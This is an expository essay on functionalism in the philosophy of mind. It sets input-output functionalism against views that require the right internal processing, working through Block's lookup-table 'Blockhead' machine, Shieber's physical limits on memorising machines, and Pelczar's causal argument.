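# Functionalist arguments that cognition requires more than the right inputs and outputs

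## Functionalism and the difference between surface and interior

Functionalism is the theory in the philosophy of mind that what makes a state a belief, a desire or a pain is the part it plays in a larger system, and that the system's material does not matter in itself. The theory came to prominence in the last third of the twentieth century and remains the most widely accepted account of mental states, according to Thomas Polger's *Functionalism* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Polger illustrates this view by comparing minds to mousetraps. A mousetrap can consist of wood and a spring, or of glue, or of poison, and it is a mousetrap because it can catch or kill mice. By contrast, a crystal as hard and clear as a diamond would not be a diamond without the right carbon lattice.

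Most functionalists hold that whether a system has a mind depends on how it produces its outputs, whereas a mousetrap can use any mechanism that works. On their view, a system could respond to every input exactly as a thinker would and still have no beliefs and no intelligence, because the wrong kind of process connects its inputs to its outputs. It might, for example, find each response in an enormous stored list. A minority hold that the inputs and outputs settle the matter. Understanding this disagreement requires a fairly exact idea of what a functional role is and of where a system's surface stops and its interior starts.

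### Roles and the states that fill them

In *What is Functionalism?*, Ned Block (1996) introduces the idea of roles with a machine that tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. The machine has two internal states, S1 and S2, and starts in S1.

| | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Receives a "1" | Emits "Odd", goes to S2 | Emits "Even", goes to S1 |

The table fully defines S1. To be in S1 is to be in the first of two states, where a "1" received in the first produces "Odd" and a move to the second, and a "1" received in the second produces "Even" and a move back. Gears or transistors could do this. Whatever physical state plays this role in a particular machine *realises* S1, and because many kinds of physical state could play it, S1 is *multiply realisable*. A system realises the table only if it would also have followed the table had the inputs been different.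 A bucket of water therefore doesn't realise it just because someone shouts "one" at the bucket twice and afterwards labels its successive physical states S1 and S2 and its exchanges of heat "Odd" and "Even".

Functionalists treat mental states as Block treats S1, except that the inputs are sensory stimulation, the outputs are behaviour and the table is vastly larger. Functionalism was an alternative to two older theories, the identity theory and behaviourism. Identity theorists held that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all feel pain, although their brains are unlikely to share the same physical-chemical state. Behaviourists identified a mental state with a disposition to behave, but no belief or desire produces any particular behaviour by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism*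 (2004) gives the example of Gene, who enjoys singing in the rain and so takes no umbrella despite believing that it is going to rain.

So a functional definition has to bring in other mental states, and the difficulty is to do that without going in a circle. David Lewis, in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), defined a mental state as the occupant of a causal role: whatever state has the specified causal connections to stimuli, to responses and to other mental states. The method is to write out a psychological theory, replace each mental word with a variable, and say that there are states which fit. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), gives a toy theory on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and an "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. The definition then comes out as follows:

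*x* is in pain if and only if there are states P and Q such that skin damage causes P, P causes both Q and an "ouch", Q causes brow wrinkling, and *x* is in P.

The right-hand side of the definition contains no mental terms. Block adds that one could easily build a gadget with artificial skin, a brow and a tape-recorded "ouch" that satisfied the definition but felt no pain, so a serious definition needs a much richer theory.

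Functionalists disagree about whether pain is the role or the state that fills it. Role functionalists identify pain with the higher-level property of being in some state that fills the role, while realiser functionalists identify it with the state that fills the role in a given creature. That state might be the firing of certain nerve fibres in humans and something else in Martians. Lewis used "pain" in the realiser sense, and Block illustrates the idea with a lottery in which the winning number may be 17 in one draw and 596 in another, though the two numbers have nothing in common that made them win. The distinction allows a philosopher to say that a belief is a complicated inner state and that its effect at the surface makes it a belief.

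### Surface, wiring and what lies between

Two machines can produce the same outputs from the same inputs through different processes. For example, a second parity machine might cycle through four states, emitting "Odd", "Even", "Odd", "Even". It matches the two-state machine on every sequence of inputs. Block calls such systems *weakly equivalent*, and calls systems *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same combination of processes to connect input to output. Whether the two parity machines share a functional organisation depends on the level of detail at which they are described. Treating the four-state machine's first and third states as one state, and its second and fourth as another, gives the same table as the two-state machine. Anyone who claims that minds need a certain organisation therefore has to specify the level of detail.

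Michael Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* (2026) distinguishes a brain's surfaces from its internal wiring. The *input surface* consists of the parts that the world outside the brain influences directly, and the *output surface* consists of the parts that directly influence that world. In a human being these are the sensory neurons and the motor neurons, and in an artificial neural network they are the input and output layers. The world outside the brain includes the rest of the body, which is the brain's immediate environment. Pelczar counts only influences that depend on the parts' belonging to a brain, which excludes influences such as the pull of Pluto's gravity on every brain cell. Everything between the two surfaces is the *internal wiring*, which consists of interneurons and pyramidal cells in a brain and hidden layers in a network.

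A brain's *input-output properties* are those it has because of the states of its input and output surfaces at various times, and because of how the output states depend on the input states. Its *interstitial properties* are the properties of its internal wiring. The distinction is slightly blurred in real brains, where signals from deeper inside also reach the sensory neurons. Pelczar therefore counts as input only the component of the input surface's state that comes from outside, as one might separate the thumb's contribution to the shape of a piece of dough from the dough's own resistance. This separation is possible in principle, but an observer would have to know something about the wiring to make it.

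### From behaviourism to organicism

Pelczar uses these terms to state two rival views. According to *input-output functionalism*, it is at least naturally necessary that systems with identical input-output properties have identical mental properties, if they have any, and that systems with similar input-output properties have correspondingly similar mental ones. *Mainstream functionalists* make the same claim about global functional organisation, by which Pelczar means the detailed neuron-level processing throughout the brain, including its wiring. They add that it is naturally possible for a mindless system to have exactly the same input-output properties as a system with a mind. Something is naturally possible if the actual laws of nature permit it, which is a stricter test than whether it avoids contradiction.

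A brain's global organisation includes its input-output properties, so input-output functionalists can agree that two brains with identical global organisation have identical minds. They disagree with functionalists who require more than the right inputs and outputs about whether a system could match a brain's input-output properties and still have no mind.

Pelczar puts both views in the middle of a spectrum. Behaviourism is at the liberal end, and holds that anything with the bodily dispositions of a being with a mind has a mind. *Organicism* is at the conservative end, and holds that only a biological organism can have a mind comparable to a human one. On that view, a robot running the same algorithms as a human brain would have no such mind. Pelczar's figurehead for the liberal end is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in June 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient,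 based on his conversations with it. The figurehead for the conservative end is Block, who answered that month that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly by electrochemical signals, and that it would be foolish to think this unimportant.

Examples help distinguish neighbouring views on the spectrum. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007) imagine Jane, who behaves normally because puppeteers control her from a distance. A behaviourist might credit Jane with a mind like ours. An input-output functionalist would not, because on that view most of the states responsible for her behaviour have to be inside her. A second example is a humanoid robot whose artificial brain has the same inputs and outputs as a human brain but runs quite different algorithms in between. The input-output functionalist accepts that the robot has a human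 sort of mind, while the mainstream functionalist denies it or at least doubts it. If the robot's silicon brain also had the human organisation, the mainstream functionalist would accept that it had such a mind, and only the organicist would remain unconvinced.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson take the mainstream view that input-output functionalism is false and that how things are inside matters. Pelczar defends input-output functionalism with a causal argument and an evolutionary one, and claims Lewis and the Australian philosopher David Armstrong as predecessors. That claim is open to question. In its favour, a brain has its power to cause behaviour in virtue of its input-output properties, and Armstrong and Lewis both tie mental states to behaviour. But Lewis's definition also mentions causal connections to other mental states, and Block held in 1978 that functionalists characteristically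 would deny that a system with all the right input-output relations had a desire if its inner states were not causally related in the right way. Pelczar concedes that Armstrong never explicitly makes the identification with input-output properties.

### Thinking and feeling

Pelczar separates *cognitive* properties from *phenomenal* ones. Cognitive properties include being intelligent, having beliefs and desires, believing that there is a tiger nearby, and knowing how to elude it. Phenomenal properties are those that make it feel like something to be in a state, such as having a toothache. Pelczar marks the boundary with the philosopher's zombie, an imagined physical duplicate of a person that has no conscious experience. Your cognitive properties are the mental properties you would share with your zombie twin.

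One reason to treat beliefs and desires separately from conscious experience is that people posit them to explain one another's behaviour, whereas conscious experience, in Pelczar's view, is not an explanatory posit. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson also leave feeling out of their discussion. They observe that no special feel goes with intelligence, and that input-output functionalism should be most attractive as an account of intelligence, since intelligence seems to consist largely in the ability to deliver answers.

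Some philosophers reject the division between thought and experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several, including John Searle and Galen Strawson, who think that beliefs and desires have their own qualitative character. If they are right, a zombie might not believe anything in the sense that people do, and a requirement for consciousness could also be a requirement for thought. Lewis (1980) resists the division for a different reason, arguing in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* that because pain is a feeling, a theory of what it is to be in pain is already a theory of how pain feels. Pelczar takes an intermediate position, identifying cognitive properties with input-output properties but claiming only that input-output properties fix experience by natural law.

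### Which inputs and outputs count

No two brains have exactly the same surface, and nobody thinks that believing that voles are mammals requires a particular number of motor neurons. An input-output functionalist therefore has to say which input-output properties are relevant. They can describe these properties more or less generically, and can include or leave out their relations to things outside the brain.

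Block doubted that functionalists could describe outputs adequately. If outputs are movements of arms and legs, the theory excludes snake-like creatures and creatures that communicate by magnetic fields, some of which could surely have minds. Block calls this *chauvinism*. If the theory doesn't specify what kind of thing an output is, a wealthy hobbyist could manipulate the economy of Bolivia until its financial quantities mirrored somebody's psychology. The theory would then attribute mental states to the Bolivian economy, and Block takes it as given that it has none. Functionalists also can't describe an output as "punching the offending person", because the phrase presupposes a mind. For this reason, Armstrong had insisted that "behaviour" in such definitions must mean merely physical behaviour.

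In Block's most awkward case, a person is so badly injured that brainwaves are their best means of communication. An exciting thought stands for a dot in Morse code and a dull one for a dash. The brain is now an output device, so on Pelczar's definitions the output surface would seem to include much of what used to count as wiring. Block presents all this as a shift in the burden of proof, which seems the right weight to give it. It shows that someone has to describe the inputs and outputs, and it bears on mainstream functionalism too, since its supporters also mention them.

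Block distinguishes "long-arm" inputs and outputs, which include the objects a person sees and handles, from "short-arm" ones, which stop at the surface of the body. Pelczar's inputs and outputs stop at the edge of the brain. They are the activation states of "input elements" and "output elements", which can be neurons or synthetic parts that do the same work. Pelczar holds that brains with suitably similar surface properties have similar cognitive properties, but declines to say what makes a similarity suitable.

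These surface properties include dispositions, which Pelczar spells out as conditionals: if the input surface were now in state I, the output surface would be in state O at the next moment, assuming that the brain survived. Pelczar prefers to put it as a conditional probability,

Pr(output surface in O a moment from now | input surface in I now, and the brain survives) = *x*,

with *x* suitably high. The reference to the next moment makes response time an input-output property. A system that produced all of a thinker's answers a century late would not match the thinker at the surface, and an input-output functionalist has no need to credit it with the same mind.

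### The paralysed person and the rewired brain

The remaining choice is how to connect the surface of the brain with the behaviour that leads people to attribute minds, and Pelczar compares four proposals. They use *mindlike dispositions*, Pelczar's term for the bodily dispositions that people normally take as evidence of some cognitive feature. Dispositions are better evidence than behaviour. For example, an atheist who plays a believer on stage behaves like a believer but is not disposed to continue doing so at home.

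*Neo-behaviourist functionalists* would identify cognitive properties with the input-output properties that actually sustain mindlike dispositions, though Pelczar knows of no one who has held this view. It implies that a totally paralysed person whose brain is intrinsically just like yours believes and wants nothing, because that brain sustains no bodily dispositions.

Armstrong's theory avoids the result. Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Materialism, Then and Now*, quotes Armstrong's definition of a mental state as a state "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour", which leaves science to discover which neural states cause the behaviour. A state can be apt to cause behaviour even when something blocks it, so the paralysed person keeps their beliefs. Pelczar calls this *black box functionalism* and objects to it with the case of Joe, based on an example of Lewis's. Joe is sane. Surgeons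 disconnect Joe's brain from the body and reconnect it in a new way, without changing the brain itself, and Joe's body now has the dispositions of someone insane. Joe has presumably not gone mad, since the brain has not changed. But this means the brain always had the power to sustain insane-looking dispositions. If having that power were enough to make someone insane, Joe would have been insane from the start, and everyone would have countless beliefs and desires that correspond to nothing they have ever been disposed to do.

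Armstrong could answer that "apt" means apt in normal circumstances, and Pelczar finds that phrase in Armstrong's account of purposes. Lewis built a theory on this idea. According to *Lewisian functionalism*, a person's cognitive properties are the brain properties that *normally* sustain the relevant dispositions in members of that person's population. In *Of Mice and Madmen*, Elliott explains that everyday psychology is a theory about populations and predicts some exceptions, so a man with total paralysis can be in the state that plays the pain role in people generally even though it does not play that role in him. Joe also counts as sane on this theory, because his brain is not in a state that normally goes with insanity in human beings.

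A drawback of Lewis's account is that it makes a person's mind depend on other people. Pelczar imagines atoms coming together by chance to form a person with a brain just like yours but Joe's sort of wiring to the body, disposed to act as if voles were lizards. Pelczar argues that this person is the only member of their population, so whatever their brain does is normal, and Lewis must say they believe voles to be lizards even though their brain is just like yours. Lewis did allow other ways of choosing the population, including using our own because the mental words are ours, so a defender may be able to avoid this conclusion. Elliott raises a different problem. One individual makes no noticeable difference to what is typical in a population of billions. One can therefore define a gerrymandered state that coincides with the usual pain state in everyone except George, and in George coincides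 with whatever state he is in. This state fits the typical role of pain as well as the natural one does, so George counts as being in pain on one perfectly good interpretation and not on another. Elliott regards this as a fault in the details, not a reason to give up Lewis's approach.

Pelczar's own proposal, *perimetric functionalism*, drops the dependence on bodies and populations. It identifies a brain's cognitive properties with its *perimetric* properties, meaning the states of its input and output elements over time together with the dispositions just described. These properties are intrinsic, so a brain could have them even if nothing else existed. The proposal gives the results Pelczar thinks are right for the paralysed person, Joe before and after surgery, and the accidental duplicate. But some mental states seem to depend on a person's history or surroundings. Block notes that a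 newly made duplicate of you would not remember your childhood, because it had no childhood, and that on Putnam's view a person surrounded by a different liquid that resembled water would have no beliefs about water. Block therefore restricts functionalism to states that depend only on what is within the person, and perimetric functionalism seems to need the same restriction.

Perimetric functionalism also lacks Armstrong and Lewis's explanation that a state is a belief because of its connection with a certain kind of behaviour. Pelczar can say only that a brain whose surface is like a known believer's has similar beliefs, and accepts this limitation. If explorers found living alien brains in vats, unlike any known brain and with no hint of the bodies they had once controlled, a perimetric functionalist could not tell them what those brains believed.

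In the cases of Joe and the paralysed person, the whole brain stays the same, wiring as well as surface, so a mainstream functionalist can say the mind stays the same because the wiring does. The cases therefore give less support to the perimeter than they may seem to, though they do count against making the mind depend on the body or on the neighbours. Testing whether the surface or the interior matters requires a system with a thinker's input-output properties but a different interior.

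## The lookup-table machine as a test case

The best-known system of this kind is a machine that finds every reply in a stored list. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes it in detail, and philosophers now call it Blockhead. Most find it obvious that the machine doesn't think. Whether that judgment supports mainstream functionalism depends on what the machine does, how big it would have to be, and what kind of possibility the argument needs.

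### Block's target

Block began with the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else. If intelligence is defined as passing the test, whether a machine counts as intelligent depends on the judge. A very perceptive judge might reject a thinking machine because of its machine-like style, and a simple program might fool a gullible one. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and answering with stock questions, yet Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to talk to it in private.

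Block therefore gave the behaviourist a better definition, the *neo-Turing Test conception*. It defines intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal stimuli. Because the definition requires sensible responses, it no longer depends on a judge. Block doubted that anyone could define "sensibly" without presupposing intelligence, but granted for the sake of argument that someone could. The definition uses "capacity" instead of "disposition" because a paralysed person, or a clever person pretending to be stupid, can think without being disposed to give good answers.

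The usual objections to behaviourism don't apply to this definition. Putnam imagined perfect actors who are in pain but never show it, and one can also imagine actors who show every sign of pain but feel none. It is much harder to imagine a being with no intelligence that could pretend to be intelligent in every possible conversation without a slip, because the pretence seems to require intelligence. Block intended his machine as an example of such a being.

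### Lists, trees and spreadsheets

The machine's builders start with every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The number of such strings is finite because English has a finite number of words. The builders keep only the strings that read as a conversation in which the second party replies sensibly. A nonsensical reply counts as sensible if the first party asked for nonsense. A large team with a great deal of time and money could in principle write out this list. Block suggests that they might keep the replies consistent by imagining what one particular person, such as an Aunt Bertha, would say.

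The machine stores the list and searches it. When the questioner types sentence A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it shows is the programmers'.

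A second version replaces the list with a tree. The list repeats the same opening for every way a conversation might continue, and it includes many alternative replies where one would do. The tree stores a single reply to each possible opening sentence. From that reply, a branch runs to each sentence the questioner might type next, and each of those again has a single reply.

Block's arithmetic starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, quite arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. If any of the 10^15 sentences could fill any of the 100 places, the number of strings is

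(10^15)^100 = 10^1500.

This is an upper limit for the list, because the programmers would strike out every string with a silly reply in it. In the tree, the machine's fifty replies are fixed by what has gone before and only the questioner's fifty sentences vary, so the number of complete branches is

(10^15)^50 = 10^750.

The tree is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of 10^750, and still has vastly more branches than the universe has particles.

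McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, arrives at a far larger number by letting the questioner type up to 500 characters at a time. Even with inputs limited mainly to 10,000 common words, he counts about 3.3 × 10^367 possibilities for a single turn. He puts the whole tree at about 10^17,500 nodes, although fifty such turns would give over 10^18,000. The table also has to store timings, since the machine must match a thinker's response times. If it divides 40,803 by 203 as quickly as it adds 347 to 702, the judge will become suspicious.

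Block extends the machine from typing to the behaviour of a whole body. This requires a finite number of possible stimuli in a finite time, and Block gives two reasons to expect that. First, one could cover a person's sense organs with a surface that rounds off every stimulus, say from 0.111… units to 0.11, and fine enough rounding would not affect behaviour. Second, there could be Martians whose eyes deliver a series of black-and-white dot pictures, and nobody would deny them intelligence for that reason. Programmers could then in principle store a movement for every possible sequence of stimuli. There would be far more sequences than for conversation, since a grid of 100 by 100 dots, refreshed ten times a second, allows 2^100,000 different sequences in one second, or about 10^30,000.

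Pelczar describes a Blockhead with a human body. A computer replaces your brain and connects by radio to the nerve endings in your body. It runs a workbook of numbered spreadsheets, each with three columns. The first column lists the possible states of the body's sensory surfaces, the second gives the muscle state to produce in response, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next.

A single sheet would not be enough, because it would always pair the same input with the same output, and the body it controlled could never learn. Even the odd-and-even machine of the previous section needs two sheets, since it has to answer "Odd" to the first "1" and "Even" to the second:

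| | Input | Output | Next sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet 1 | "1" | "Odd" | 2 |
| Sheet 2 | "1" | "Even" | 1 |

The machine's only record of its past is which sheet is open. If a dog bites the body, the third column leads to a sheet with a different response to the sight of that dog. A human life involves an enormous number of such changes, so the workbook needs an enormous number of sheets.

### Psychologism

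If the machine meets the neo-Turing Test conception but has no intelligence, the conception is false. Block draws a more general conclusion, called *psychologism*, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the information processing that produces it. More exactly, two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do in other circumstances, yet a difference in their processing could make one fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all.

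Block uses another group of Martians to explain why psychologism isn't chauvinistic, though it may look that way. These Martians behave just as we do, and we read their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists then discover that the two species process information differently, as if their designers had made different engineering choices. For example, one design might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while another might first translate them into an artificial language that makes their logical form explicit. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent. Psychologism doesn't imply this conclusion. It claims only that behaviour produced by at least one kind of processing isn't intelligent, so it can rule out the lookup table without requiring every thinker to be built like us.

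But this modest doctrine leaves largely open what thinking does require. Block suggests that the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, perhaps to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving, but admits to being unable to say much more. Block points out that if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. That seems right, provided we can be as sure that the machine doesn't think as we are that paper clips aren't alive.

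McDermott disputes the claim that the lookup-table machine has no mental states. Suppose an ordinary program models the mind of Aunt Bertha, the person the machine imitates, well enough to have beliefs and desires. Programmers often make code faster by "unrolling" a loop, which means writing out its repetitions one after another. Because the conversation lasts an hour and has a finite number of possible inputs, one could in principle unroll the entire model into a huge collection of if-then statements equivalent to the lookup table. Every step preserves the program's behaviour, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which its mental states would disappear.

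The table could still be mindless even if there is no sharp boundary, because gradual changes can add up to a real difference, as when a man loses his hair one strand at a time. But McDermott weakens the impression that the table is obviously mindless, which comes largely from picturing a clerk who looks up answers that other people have thought of.

### Does the machine talk like a thinker?

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, Block hasn't described two systems with the same behaviour and different minds, and the example supports a version of behaviourism. Ben-Yami agrees with Wittgenstein's remark that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

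The objection needs some behaviour that would distinguish the machine from an intelligent person. One candidate is its ignorance of the news, since the programmers finished the list before the conversation started. Block replies that a person can be intelligent and know nothing of current events, as Robinson Crusoe might after twenty-five years away, and that the programmers could always update the list. Another is the time limit. The machine stops responding once its strings run out, but people also stop talking eventually, and nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years.

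A critic could answer that people could go on indefinitely if it weren't for death, boredom and limited memory, whereas the list is finite by nature. Block thinks anyone who argues this has already conceded the point, because stating the idealisation requires separating a person's language mechanisms from their memory and motivation, and a behaviourist isn't entitled to talk about such mechanisms. Neither is an input-output functionalist, if the separation depends on what happens between input and output.

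The machine's isolation is a better candidate. A typing machine may produce the sentence "It is raining", but nothing it does depends on the rain, and it never uses a word in dealing with the thing the word stands for. An ordinary speaker differs in both respects, so the typing machine is a poor test of psychologism. This objection doesn't apply to the whole-body machine, which would look out of the window and fetch an umbrella exactly when you would. Extending the objection to that machine would require rejecting the assumption that its behaviour matches yours, and the most direct reason to reject it is that no such machine could exist.

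### How long a lookup table could keep talking

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is conceptually possible, so that passing a Turing Test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But Shieber argues that a memorising machine could not pass a serious test in our universe. Suppose that every region of space about 10^-35 metres across could store one bit. The universe could then hold at most about 10^184 bits, which Shieber rounds up to 10^200. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2^*n* likely texts of *n* characters. A table with at least one bit for each of them can therefore cover conversations of only

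*n* = log₂(10^200) ≈ 670 characters,

or about 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. Each further character doubles the size of the table. Even if the universe held 10^1200 bits, the limit would still be under five minutes.

A smaller table might pass by luck if the judge asked only questions it covered. Shieber deals with this by repeating the test with randomly chosen sequences of questions. If a machine could handle at most half of all possible sequences, the chance that it would handle more than three quarters of a random sample of *k* is less than e^(−*k*/16). That is about 1 in 500 for a hundred tests and about 1 in 10^27 for a thousand. A good record in the few conversations a judge can observe is therefore strong evidence of how the machine would do in others.

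Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, also takes account of the time that signals need to travel. At five bits a word and 200 words a minute, speech carries about 16.7 bits a second. If a memory of radius *r* holds *αr*³ bits, where *α* depends on how densely it stores them, it can cover a conversation that lasts

*t* = log₂(*αr*³) / 16.7 seconds.

For a memory the size of the universe this gives 36.6 seconds. But a signal from more than 36.6 light-seconds away could not arrive before the conversation ended, so most of that memory would be useless. Shieber repeats the calculation with the smaller radius, and then with other assumptions about storage:

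| Assumed memory | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, ignoring signal time | 36.6 seconds |
| The same density, allowing for signal time | about 27 seconds |
| Capacity limited by surface area, allowing for signal time | about 18 seconds |
| One mile in radius, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The limit in the third row comes from work on quantum gravity, according to which the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume.

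The figure of 36.6 seconds depends on the size of the universe, and a bigger universe could have the same laws. Allowing for signal time shortens the estimate and also removes this dependence, because the speed of light limits how much of the memory is usable, however big the universe is. A short summary of the work, Shieber's *…“blockhead” argument…* (2015), gives "the brute laws of physics" as the only assumptions.

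### Block's replies

Block anticipated the complaint about size. The main reply is that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because behaviourists usually presented their theories as analyses of mental concepts. If being intelligent just means having a certain capacity, a single conceivable case of the capacity without intelligence refutes the analysis, whether or not anyone could build it. In an online discussion decades later, NedBlock (2010) agreed that the machine was impossible but wrote "that is OK because the point is a conceptual one".

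This argument answers someone who defines intelligence as passing the Turing test. But as McDermott reports, the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argue that Turing wasn't offering a definition. On their reading, he claimed only that a machine that does well in the test thinks in the actual world, so a machine that couldn't exist in the actual world is no counterexample. McDermott doesn't see why other possible worlds matter. They matter to what the test is for, because a test can be completely reliable in our world without defining intelligence, and Shieber defends the Turing test only as a reliable test.

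Block also suggested that the machine might be physically possible. He wrote that contemporary physics did not rule out a region where matter is infinitely divisible, and that the tapes could fit there in a space the size of a human head. Shieber answers that the surface-area limit applies however finely matter is divided, in which case Block's suggestion fails.

Block had a further reply in case the suggestion failed. Suppose someone proposes the neo-Turing Test conception as a law of human psychology. The machine might break the laws of physics, which govern how much information fits into a given space, without breaking any law of psychology. People with exactly our psychology could live in a world where such machines existed. The conception would be false in that world, so it can't be a psychological law.

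Block also proposed making the test easier by using Basic English, which has only 850 words, and by having the machine imitate an ordinary person who gets bored, misreads questions and wanders off the subject. A hybrid with a few trees and some of ELIZA's tricks might then pass. McDermott objects that these shortcuts replace the example with a different one. A program that stores the judge's name and inserts it into later replies no longer has a separate entry for every conversation, and nobody has shown that a handful of such tricks would let a trivial program pass. Block concedes that tricks can only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

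### Logical and natural possibility

Mainstream functionalists, as Pelczar defines them, have to show more than Block did, because they claim that a mindless input-output duplicate is *naturally* possible. They can't establish this with a machine that would violate the laws of nature, even if it would clearly be mindless. Pelczar uses Blockhead to illustrate the disagreement, but notes that its brain would need more resources than the physical universe contains.

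A lack of resources isn't the same as natural impossibility, because the laws of nature might allow a larger universe. Shieber's calculation with signal time rules out that possibility for any table that has to answer as fast as a person does. The whole-body version is even less feasible, because just one of Pelczar's spreadsheets needs a row for every possible state of the input surface. If that surface had only a thousand elements, each either on or off, the sheet would need 2^1000 rows, or about 10^301, which is far more than Shieber's limit on the number of bits in the entire universe.

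The one way around this is to choose a very limited mind for the table to match, since the definition requires a match with only *some* system that has a mind. A table small enough to exist could match the responses of a being that received typed messages through a single wire and lived for five seconds. But few people have firm views about whether such a being would think, so the example wouldn't persuade anyone who wasn't already convinced.

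Even if the lookup-table machine is physically impossible, it still counts against some opponents, including Pelczar, whose theory identifies cognitive properties with input-output properties. Block points out that such an identity fails if there is any genuinely possible situation, even one with different laws of nature, in which one is present without the other. For example, if water is H₂O, there couldn't be water without H₂O under any laws. So if a mindless lookup-table machine is possible under different laws of nature, Pelczar's identity claim is false.

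A more cautious input-output functionalist could claim only that, given the actual laws of nature, anything with a thinker's input-output properties thinks. Neither the lookup table nor Block's argument about the laws of psychology, which depends on a world with different physics, refutes this claim. Block has another argument against it, which doesn't use the machine. If intelligence and the capacity for sensible responses always go together as a matter of natural law, something presumably explains why. Perhaps intelligence requires a certain cognitive structure, and everything with that structure has the capacity. But then, Block argues, we should identify intelligence with the structure and not with the capacity. This is a good reason to consider internal processing, though it fits poorly with Block's Martians, who were meant to show that there may be no single kind of processing behind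 all intelligent behaviour.

### Networks as a better case

Pelczar finds artificial neural networks more interesting than Blockheads. A network doesn't store a separate response to each possible input. It calculates its output through a fixed number of connections, which can also handle inputs it has never received before, so it doesn't need the enormous storage that makes the lookup table impossible. We also know that a system with human input-output properties can fit inside a skull and respond in time, because human brains do. No one has proved that a network could match a person's input-output behavior exactly while working very differently inside, but Shieber's limits don't rule it out. Pelczar thinks that networks that meet the input-output functionalist's standard but fail the mainstream one may soon exist, if they don't already.

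With a network, however, it is much less clear that the system is mindless. Some mainstream functionalists may only doubt that a robot with such a brain has a mind, and doubt is not enough to show that a mindless duplicate is possible. There is similar uncertainty about other devices that Block described. One simulates a person by computing the paths of all the particles in that person's body. Others compute changes in the person's neurons or psychological mechanisms. Block thought each device in this sequence was more likely to be physically possible than the one before. He called these devices "arguably" unintelligent and did not compare any of them to a toaster. Shieber reports that by 2002 Block thought even this qualified claim went too far for the device that simulates psychological mechanisms.

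A mainstream functionalist who relies on a network therefore can't just point out that its workings are stupid. They have to say which internal feature it lacks and why a system without that feature couldn't think.

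## The case for input and output alone, and what an answer must show

One answer is that the network lacks nothing. Pelczar argues that a brain's input-output properties already fill the roles of beliefs, desires and intelligence, so anything with the right input-output properties has these too. Pelczar starts from the idea that people posit beliefs to explain things. Beliefs explain behaviour by causing it, and they help explain why animals have brains, since brains evolved because thinking is useful. Pelczar builds one argument on each kind of explanation, and admits that each contains a premise a mainstream functionalist could resist.

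### The causal argument

The causal argument concerns mindlike dispositions and the corresponding behaviour. It has two premises and a conclusion:

- C1. Our cognitive features are whatever is primarily responsible for our mindlike behaviour and dispositions.
- C2. What is primarily responsible for them is a set of input-output features of our brains.
- C3. So our cognitive features are input-output features of our brains.

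Pelczar uses "primarily responsible" to mean that the features are typically the immediate causes of the behaviour and directly sustain the dispositions. The conclusion is only about our brains, but it would apply to machines too. If believing that voles are mammals is just having a certain input-output property, anything with that property believes that voles are mammals.

Pelczar regards C2 as uncontroversial, apart from some reflexes, and C1 as a platitude. We ordinarily think that beliefs cause behaviour directly, not just by causing something else that causes it, though a belief may occasionally result from behaviour or merely accompany it. Unlike Armstrong and Lewis, Pelczar doesn't claim that C1 is true by definition, and the argument only requires it to be true.

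Pelczar concedes that C1 is open to challenge. Our ordinary thinking may be mistaken, and beliefs may be interstitial features that support the immediate causes of behaviour, or a combination of those features and the input-output features they support. Pelczar replies that this objection is only as strong as the reasons for thinking that cognition needs more than the input-output features.

A newly made duplicate of you would describe your childhood in your words, but it wouldn't remember that childhood because it didn't live through it. A mental feature can therefore involve more than whatever produces the behaviour. Belief might require the right internal workings, much as remembering requires the right past.

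### How far upstream beliefs act

Everyday explanations of behaviour seem to place beliefs several steps before movement. Suppose you pick up an umbrella because you believe it is going to rain. The belief contributes to your decision to take the umbrella only because you also want to stay dry. After you decide, motor neurons fire, which is the last event in your brain before your arm moves.

Gene, who enjoys singing in the rain, could have had the same belief and left the umbrella at home. If beliefs affect behaviour only together with other mental states, and often through a decision, it is hard to maintain that we ordinarily think they affect it directly.

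The argument has a problem because "primarily responsible" is ambiguous. If it means the nearest cause in the brain, C2 is true of behaviour, since the motor neurons are on the output surface, but C1 is no longer a platitude. If it means only an important cause, C1 is a platitude, but C2 is no longer obvious, because many events in the internal wiring are also important causes.

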